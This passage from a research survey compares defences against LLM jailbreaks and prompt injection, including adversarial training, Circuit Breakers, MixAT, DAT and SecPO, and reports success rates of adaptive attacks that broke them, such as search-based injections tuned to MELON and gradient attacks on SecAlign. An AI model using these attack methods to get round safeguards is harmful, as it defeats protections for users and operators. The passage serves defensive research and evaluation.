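C / (s⁴ + r⁴) + a constant

where C depends on the attack and the embedding table, and s is the least that the table stretches any input. A larger r in training lowers the first term, though not the constant. But the attacker in this theorem shifts ordinary numbers by a limited amount and never has to choose whole tokens. The proof therefore explains how robustness in embedding space can carry over to another continuous space, but not how it carries over to text.

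Much of the continuous attack's search also covers points that don't correspond to any text, and Zhang and colleagues found that rounding such a point to a real token usually makes the attack fail. A model can learn to refuse at thousands of these points without being trained on the ones that do correspond to text.

Readable rewordings are even further away. "What did people put in pancakes in the 1950s?" has more words than "Give me a pancake recipe", and different ones, so small changes to the embeddings of one will not produce the other. This may be why PAIR still succeeded so often on Mistral in 2024.

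### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to the activations deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may more directly expose the mechanisms that produce a harmful reply.

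In earlier, untargeted versions, the attack only pushed the model away from the desired reply. Sheshadri and colleagues push the model towards a particular harmful reply. They change the activations at four layers spread through the model, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's positions. In their tests, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

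On Llama-3-8B they compared plain refusal training with a version that also attacked the embeddings and activations. GCG succeeded on 19.7% of requests to the original model, 3.9% after plain refusal training and 0.9% after the full method. Most of the drop therefore came from training without any attack, unlike in the test by Xhonneux and colleagues, so the loss and the data matter as well as the perturbation. The benefit of attacking the model during training is clearer with PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after plain refusal training but fell to 3.3% after the full method. Because the full method combines two kinds of continuous attack, these figures don't show how much attacking the activations contributed.

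Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that the full method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 on Llama 2, but only 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The inner attack still uses the most computing. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight attack steps take about two thirds of the computing in latent training. They build the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model, train far fewer parameters, and save 29.6% per step with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested this on classifiers, not chatbots.

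The results have been hard to reproduce. Dékány and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released and found that at least one of seven attacks worked for 40% of requests. When they retrained the model with the published code, the figure was 67.5%, and the model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 79% to 58%.

### Changing the route to a harmful reply

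*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Circuit Breakers, a method without the inner search. An attacker can elicit a harmful reply in many ways, but the model must represent that reply to write it. The method therefore trains on harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, and changes the activations they produce.

It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. If a is the original activation on some text and b the new one, the two losses are

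rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between a and b), on harmful replies

retain loss = length of (a − b), on ordinary conversations and refusals

Suppose a harmful reply originally produced the activation (3, 4). If training moves it to (4, −3), the two are at right angles, so their cosine and the rerouting loss are both zero. Later layers then receive an activation unlike the one that led to the harmful text, and the reply tends to break down. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts to weighting it and the retain loss equally.

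On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%, and an input-embedding attack's from 80.4% to 9.6%. A conversation quality score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. But Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to the embedding attack.

### Starting from readable prompts

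If readable rewordings lie outside the region around a training prompt, a developer can add some of them to the training set. MixAT does this with paraphrases based on 40 strategies of persuasion. For half of the training batches it rewrites the harmful request before it attacks the embeddings:

N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and no change in δ is longer than r }

CAT covers a small region around one request, and MixAT covers a similar region around each of many rewordings. Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with simpler mixtures on Zephyr-7B. In the fifth column, a request counts as broken if any of seven attacks worked. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests come from XSTest, a set designed to reveal needless refusals.

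| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and CAT, separately | 10% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
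| MixAT with some GCG strings | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases alone protected well against PAIR and TAP, which also write readable prompts, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. CAT had the opposite weakness, so neither form of training could replace the other, but a simple mixture of the two removed most of both weaknesses. R2D2 looks strong in the first three columns, but persuasive paraphrases still worked against it on 65% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 45%.

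MixAT is also cheap. Training Zephyr with it cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2, partly because MixAT used fewer than half as many training steps as CAT. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training raised the cost to $80, even though the search ran for only 100 steps per string.

The results for usefulness were most favourable on Zephyr. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of requests that at least one attack could break to 25%, compared with 82.5% for CAT, but the model answered only 40% of the harmless requests, down from 98%. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack could break 7.5% of requests, and the model answered 47.2% of the harmless requests.

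### Sampling the prompts people might write

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* introduced *distributional adversarial training* (DAT) in February 2026. DAT replaces hand-picked paraphrasing strategies with a model of which prompts lead to harmful replies. The paper distinguishes search error, where the inner search misses the strongest attack near a training prompt, from data error, where the training prompts don't represent the prompts people might write. Even a perfect search around every training prompt would leave the data error, and with it data-specific weaknesses such as vulnerability to requests in the past tense. CAT mainly addresses model-specific weaknesses.

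DAT tackles both errors in turn:

1. Take the harmful reply that belongs to each of 100 training requests.
2. Use LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, to generate 1,000 prompts for that reply.
3. Send the prompts to the model under training and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful replies according to the StrongREJECT judge.
4. Run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a penalty that keeps the model's replies to ordinary prompts close to the original ones.

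The limit on the embedding changes is too large to have any practical effect, so the region it allows contains every token, as containment requires. But the search takes only 20 steps on Llama 3 and 40 on Qwen, and it explores little of that region.

The paper supports step 2 with a theorem. For a harmful reply y, let q(x | y) be the true distribution of prompts that lead to it and p(x | y) the diffusion model's version. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most 2M times that distance. Averaging over all harmful replies gives

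|R_true − R_diffusion| ≤ 2Mε

where each R is the average worst-case loss under one of the distributions, and ε is the average distance between them.

Suppose M is 5. If ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. If ε is 0.9, they could differ by 9, which is close to the maximum possible difference of 10. The theorem assumes a value of ε that nobody has measured, and measuring it would require knowing the true distribution of human prompts. Step 3 also changes the distribution by keeping only the most effective prompts, so the bound doesn't apply to the set that DAT trains on. Even a small ε would guarantee only a good average over natural prompts, and an attacker can choose a string that occurs too rarely in human text to affect that average much.

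The paper tests the trained models on 100 new requests. Best-of-N and the plain request each get 1,000 tries, the diffusion attack gets 1,024 prompts, and an attack counts as successful if any one attempt works. These are the results on Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
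| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest rate in the "any attack" column, but its lead comes from the diffusion prompts, which the test generates with the same method as DAT's training prompts. The test requests are new, so DAT didn't merely memorise answers, but it was the only one of these models trained against this class of attack. Without the diffusion prompts, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. That range is 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10%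 for MixAT. On the other four attacks, DAT therefore has no clear advantage over CAT and may be weaker than MixAT.

The row without CAT is good evidence that the two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. When the model was trained on diffusion prompts alone, Best-of-N still had a success rate of 88%. Adding the embedding attack to training reduced this to zero and lowered GCG's success rate from 20% to 8%, but the success rate of diffusion prompts rose somewhat, from 23% to 32%.

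The choice of prompts matters more than their number. In separate tests, training on the 16 least effective prompts for each request stopped the diffusion attack on 39% of requests, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective prompts and 46% for a single effective prompt. These tests, too, measure protection only against the class of prompts used in training.

DAT affects Llama 3's usefulness about as much as CAT does. After DAT, the model's XSTest score falls from 66.0% to 46.4%, while its MMLU score stays at about 64%. (The original Llama 3 scores 98% on XSTest in the tests by Dékány and colleagues, so their scores aren't comparable with these.) Circuit Breakers doesn't appear to reduce usefulness, but its training data included XSTest. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. The model's XSTest score fell from 74.8%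 to 46.4% with DAT, 54.4% with CAT and 38.8% with MixAT.

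## The view that only an attacker who adapts to the defence can measure it

Researchers usually test a defence with existing attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. Even if those attacks fail, an attacker who knows how the defence works may be able to change them so that they succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and change.

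A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each input by the most effective attack on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. Dékány and colleagues followed this recommendation by counting a request as broken if any of seven attacks worked.

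### Defences that hid the gradient

The case for adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers. The standard attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and follows it. A defence can block this attack by making the gradient useless, without making the classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that isn't smooth. It may also vary at random from one run to the next, or vanish or explode as it passes through a very long chain of calculations.

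Thermometer encoding is the closest parallel to tokens, because it turns a continuous input into a discrete one. It writes each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.71 would change the row to 1111111000, but raising it to only 0.68 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

This defence's designers tested it with their own attack for discrete inputs. The classifier still labelled 50% of images correctly, or 80% if they had also trained it on attacked images (adversarial training). Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding had made the trained classifier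 weaker, because it had learned to resist only the designers' weaker attack.

To attack defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random. The attack cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

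Seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their original claims held up. The better one kept 47% accuracy under strong gradient attacks, which was good evidence of real but limited robustness.

If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the defence may be hiding its gradient. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be performing badly. Images built on a different model reduced the adversarially trained thermometer classifier to 67% accuracy, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues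 (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases.

Adaptive tests soon became standard, but many were not thorough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and have to be tuned to each defence.

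### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions argued that research on language models had overlooked these lessons. Developers were testing defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or running attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. The team took 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one.

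All their attacks use one of four versions of the same loop: propose candidates, score them, select the best and use the results to propose better ones.

- **Gradient:** GCG as originally published, which they ran against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model reads the part of the paper that explains the defence and makes five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case.
- **Search:** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight new versions at a time, and another model scores each from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
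- **Human:** the participants in the online contest competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The next table gives the highest success rates that Nasr and colleagues highlight for the automated attacks.

| Group | Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Search: 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search: 95% or more |
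| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning: 98%; GCG: 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Changes the activations behind harmful replies | Reinforcement learning: 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in text marked as data | Reinforcement learning: 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer replies that ignore injections | Search: 96% |
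| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text | Search: 90% or more |
| Detectors | PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | Search: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Search: 95% |

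Attacks on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instruction to act probably came from the untrusted text. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, by finding injections that happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers described the defence to the model that writes the injections, it soon learned to produce injections of that kind, and success rose to 95%.

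The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is largest for Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's standard injections. Nasr and colleagues report that the success rate against Spotlighting rose from as low as 1%, but that figure comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign. On other models, Spotlighting had much less effect even on the fixed injections. The table below covers 80 AgentDojo scenarios, except the last column, which covers all of the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

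| Defence | Fixed injections, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
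| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The results on GPT-5 Mini are the best evidence for adaptive testing. Even without a defence, the fixed injections never worked on this model, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. The results are also the main exception to the claim that these defences are useless, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47%, or about 22 fewer successful scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate on this model too. Their results also vary a lot between runs, so some of the drop with Spotlighting may be chance.

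PIGuard resisted attacks relatively well, but with it in place, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A detector that blocks that much legitimate work would need a looser setting in practice, and nobody knows how much resistance it would then keep.

### People against the automated search

In 29 of the scenarios, the search and the contest participants attacked the same defence on the same model. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios with 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

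That figure combines the results of many people, whereas the search was run once on each scenario. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that a large group of people does better than one automated run, but it is little help in comparing one skilled person with a program that can restart several times.

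The contest also shows that how strong a defence looks depends on what one counts. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of the injections that people submitted worked. The defence looks strong by that measure, but some injections still got through, which is what matters to a victim. The share of submissions that work can even be higher with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the model. Participants may have reused injections that they already knew worked.

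### What surviving GCG shows

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly in text. If an image classifier withstands a strong gradient attack, as the adversarially trained one did in 2018, that is good evidence that it is robust, but a language model may withstand GCG only because the search failed.

SecAlign's developers reported that GCG almost never succeeded against this predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that this result came mainly from tests with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

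Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, asked why GCG does so badly here. They compared it with the same search run without gradient guidance. On average the loss fell almost equally fast in both, so the gradient of the usual token-forcing loss was helping the search very little. They then used a loss based on how much attention the model's internal layers give to the injected instruction. This white-box attack succeeded 75% of the time on a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% on a SecAlign version of Llama 3.

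This resembles the hidden gradients of 2018, since the defence looked robust until someone found a more informative signal to follow. But the weak gradient may be a general problem with GCG rather than something SecAlign caused, because Ben-Tov and Sharif found that on ordinary models, shortlisting tokens at random works about as well as using GCG's gradient. The new loss also doesn't explain the whole gain. Pandya and colleagues allowed 25 tokens before the injected instruction, after it or both, while SecAlign's developers had allowed 20 after it, and GCG improved with more tokens too.

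The old warning sign of hidden gradients, a black-box attack that beats a gradient-based one, is also less useful for language models. Text-based black-box attacks often beat GCG even on models with no special defence, so such a result doesn't show that the defence hides its gradients.

GCG can still expose a weak defence. Its success rate reached 96% against RPO. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time on the paper's 70-billion-parameter model and 20.7% on its 8-billion one, although fixed injections had single-digit success rates on the larger model.

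The advice to work in text also reflects the gradient methods available in October 2025. Five months later, *Claudini*'s AI-written search algorithms broke Meta-SecAlign-70B in every test case, so a search that uses gradients well can be a very strong attack. Someone testing an open-weight model now has reason to run both text-based and gradient-based attacks.

### Objections to the adaptive standard

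The most obvious objection is that real attackers have less computing power and less information. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and they gave their search the detectors' confidence scores as well as the agent's output. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never see how a stranger's agent responds to it.

They reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. A defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computing needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that is more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day doesn't meet that standard. Athalye and colleagues argued similarly in 2018 that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

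When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, it took a median of 14 queries. The highest median for any defence and model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the search with cheaper models and put the cost of testing all 80 scenarios at under $200, even if every attempt fails. The objection about computing is therefore weak for these defences. The objection about feedback is stronger, though an attacker could practise on their own copy of a product that anyone can buy. If a provider watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts, the attacker may not get even 100 queries.

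Allowing an attack too few attempts can also mislead testers. *PISmith* (2026) reports that search-based attacks had little effect on Meta-SecAlign-8B, while its own attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, often succeeded. But it scored the search-based attacks on a single attempt. When Chen, Peng and colleagues allowed 800 attempts against a Llama model of the same size with the same defence, a genetic search succeeded in 89.1% of cases and TAP in 84.6%. The two tests used different tasks, but the number of attempts probably explains much of the difference.

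Another objection, which Nasr and colleagues accept, is that the 12 results don't form a ranking. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. The 100% rate for forcing StruQ to output a fixed phrase can't be compared directly with the 71% rate for making an agent act against its user under PIGuard. The AgentDojo results share scenarios and a search method, so those defences can be roughly compared with each other.

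A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop careless ones. PIGuard and MELON reduced the success rate of fixed injections on Gemini from 30% to zero. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks, but call them limited. Whether a detector is worth using depends on how many attackers use ready-made injections and how much ordinary work the detector blocks.

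### How the makers of the defences responded

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues concede in a later revision of their paper that Meta-SecAlign "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. *SecPO*, from October 2026, responds more fully. Its team includes developers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, as well as Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

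Chen, Peng and colleagues fault Meta-SecAlign for training only on simple, fixed injections. They instead used PAIR to search for strong injections during training, with 240 attempts for each example. They also tried attacking the embeddings, which was faster, but did not find it effective. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They then reused the injections from that run to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

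The other fault was in the loss. Both methods learn from pairs of replies to an input that contains an injection: a good reply g, which does the user's task, and a bad reply b, which obeys the injection. Training raises the margin

m = β × [ log(P(g) / P(b)) − log(P₀(g) / P₀(b)) ]

where P is a reply's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Meta-SecAlign computes P₀ on the input with the injection, where the original model tends to obey the attacker. *SecPO* computes it on the same input without the injection.

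Suppose the model in training is equally likely to give either reply. If the original model prefers the bad reply by nine to one when the injection is present, Meta-SecAlign's margin is 0.22, as though the model in training were already doing well. If the original model prefers the good reply by a thousand to one when the injection is absent, *SecPO*'s margin is −0.69, and its loss pushes the model in training towards the good reply about one and a half times as hard as Meta-SecAlign's does.

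Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the Qwen model with three attacks that they had not used in training.

| Attack | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger training attacks | With the new loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| *PISmith*, 10 attempts | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

They also ran the search from Nasr and colleagues on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios without a defence, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with *SecPO*. The model still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. In the attacks that still worked, the injection often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

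Other developers have adopted the same kind of test. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to identify what caused each of an agent's actions. Against this defence, a search adapted from the one by Nasr and colleagues, with 200 queries per case, succeeded 6.56% of the time on a Gemini model and 9.84% on a Llama model. Several older defences did much worse against the same search than they had against fixed attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker against each defended model. Its defence helped on most of the five models, but on a small Gemma model neither of the two defences tested was robust.

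These low rates are much better evidence than the near-zero rates in earlier papers. But the developers of each defence ran the tests themselves, using an automated search that learns from replies. For Tramèr and colleagues, adapting also meant having a person study the defence and redesign the attack around it. An outsider who does that to *SecPO* may well find attacks that the search missed.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also leave gradient attacks out of their main tests because, they argue, outsiders usually lack the weights and a perplexity filter easily catches unreadable strings. But Boreiko and colleagues showed that a search designed around such a filter can often get past it. *SecPO*'s weights are also public. Its developers report better resistance to GCG and one other white-box attack, but anyone who downloads the model can try the stronger gradient searches that AI agents have written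 since.

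## Does robustness to one attack class predict robustness to another?

Testing a model against every class of attack takes a lot of resources, so developers usually try a few and assume that the results hold for the rest. *SecPO*, for example, left gradient attacks out of its main tests. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what developers want a test with one attack to predict about another.

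### Three meanings of "predict"

The weakest claim is about ranking: if one model resists suffixes better than another model does, it also resists role-play better. Checking this takes success rates for both attacks on many models, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two attacks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

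A claim about defences is different: whatever lowers the success of one attack also lowers the success of the other. This needs the same model with and without each of several defences. The measure is

relative reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

The strongest claim is that if a model resists one attack, the success rate of any other attack can't exceed some limit. No number of favourable tests can prove this, because an untested attack might exceed the limit, and one such attack would refute the claim.

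Suppose suffixes succeed on three models 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, and role-play prompts succeed on the same models 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Both attacks rank the models in the same order, but resisting suffixes does not protect a model against role-play. The same would be true if a filter removed every suffix and no role-play prompts.

### The precedent from images

Researchers studied this question earlier in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that increasing robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. Their example has one reliable feature and many faint ones that are informative only when combined. Slightly changing every number in the input can reverse all the faint features, while changing one number a lot can reverse the reliable one. A classifier has to rely on one or the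 other. In their experiments, no classifier trained against several kinds of change was as robust to each as a classifier trained against that kind alone.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that a developer would probably not have planned for, such as adding artificial fog or snow to images. Results from the standard attacks, which all limit how much the pixels change, correlated strongly with one another but did not always hold for the new attacks. Training against one or several kinds of change did not protect against the kinds left out.

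The trade-off may not apply to language models. MixAT, which combines paraphrases with embedding attacks, protected a model against both PAIR and GCG, although the model also refused more harmless requests. The finding about correlated tests seems more relevant, since a tester may learn little more from five variants of GCG than from GCG alone.

### Do models rank alike?

Early jailbreak papers used different requests and judges, so nobody could combine their results into one ranking. In 2024 *HarmBench* used a single protocol to test 18 attack methods on 33 models, most of which are now old.

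Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 13 attacks on ten models, the newest from 2025, using the same set of requests. One attack, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, puts a token string found by search into a hand-written template. The table compares it with four readable attacks, including ActorBreaker, which leads the model towards the harmful answer over several conversation turns; ReNeLLM, which has a language model reword the request and hide it in another task, such as completing code; and PAP, which rewrites the request persuasively.

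| Model | Template and suffix | PAIR | ActorBreaker | ReNeLLM | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 67.5% | 70% | 83% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 51% | 79.5% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 37% | 68% | 66% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 79.5% | 76% | 91% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 99% | 54% | 69.5% | 86.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 80% | 64.5% | 81% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 47.5% | 73% | 0% | 61.5% |
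| o1-mini | 0% | 16.5% | 53% | 68.5% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 14% | 35.5% | 79.5% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 54.5% | 25% | 27% | 33.5% |

Calculated from these figures, the rank correlation between the first column and the others is 0.20 for PAIR, 0.38 for ActorBreaker, 0.56 for ReNeLLM and 0.62 for PAP. None of these is statistically significant, because with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7 for PAIR and from roughly 0 to 0.9 for PAP.

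Robustness to one readable attack predicts robustness to another only slightly better than it predicts robustness to the template-and-suffix attack. The readable attacks' correlations with each other range from 0.27 to 0.65 and average 0.48, while their correlations with the template-and-suffix attack average 0.44. These results give no reason to think that token search ranks models in an unusual way.

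The ten results in the first column also fall into two groups, so they provide less information than ten widely spread values would. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Those four are all closed, and five of the six have public weights. The search needs token probabilities, which closed services often withhold, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect what each interface returns.

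Two other studies allow the same calculation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested seven open models. Across them, the success rate of the template-and-suffix attack has a rank correlation of 0.80 with PAIR's and 0.41 with AutoDAN's. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent ready-made GCG suffixes to six models, three of them closed. The suffixes' success rate has a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with the success rates of four attacks in which a language model writes the prompt.

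All ten correlations are positive, which suggests that models differ in some general resistance to jailbreaks. Only the 0.80 correlation is statistically significant, and with ten comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The two estimates for PAIR, 0.20 and 0.80, show how much the correlation depends on which models are sampled.

### How the judge changes the ranking

A model's robustness ranking can change with the scoring method, even when the attacks and replies stay the same. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 hand-written prompts to each of seven open models and scored every reply twice. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model when a rule checked replies for refusal phrases (40.8% attack success), but the second most robust when a language model judged their content (18.4%). The rule matched only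 straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama's refusals that used curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

Across the seven models, the two judges' rankings correlate at only 0.38, no better than the typical agreement between two different attacks in the ten-model table. The content judge may also be wrong, since Niloy and Rahaman have not validated it against human labels and a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm.

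Random errors by a judge weaken a correlation, approximately according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability under attack A × reliability under attack B)

where reliability is the share of the measured variation between models that is real. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.6, a tester will observe 0.48. Errors tied to a particular model have the opposite effect. Counting curly apostrophes as compliance raises one model's rate under every attack, which makes the attacks seem to agree more than they do.

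Niloy and Rahaman also conclude that a model's size does not predict its robustness. In their data, larger models tended to be less vulnerable (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). With only seven models, the 95% interval for ρ runs from about −0.9 to 0.2, so the data neither establish a link nor rule one out.

### Does a defence against one attack work against others?

Xu and colleagues also tested five defences on two of their models. The table gives the relative reduction in each attack's success on Llama-3-8B.

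| Defence | Template and suffix | PAIR | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety instruction) | 96% | 78% | 62% |
| Llama Guard (screens prompts with a classifier) | 100% | 0% | 52% |
| Hidden State Guard (screens the model's activations) | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| Aligner (rewrites the reply) | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Circuit Breakers (retrains the activations) | 90% | 76% | 24% |

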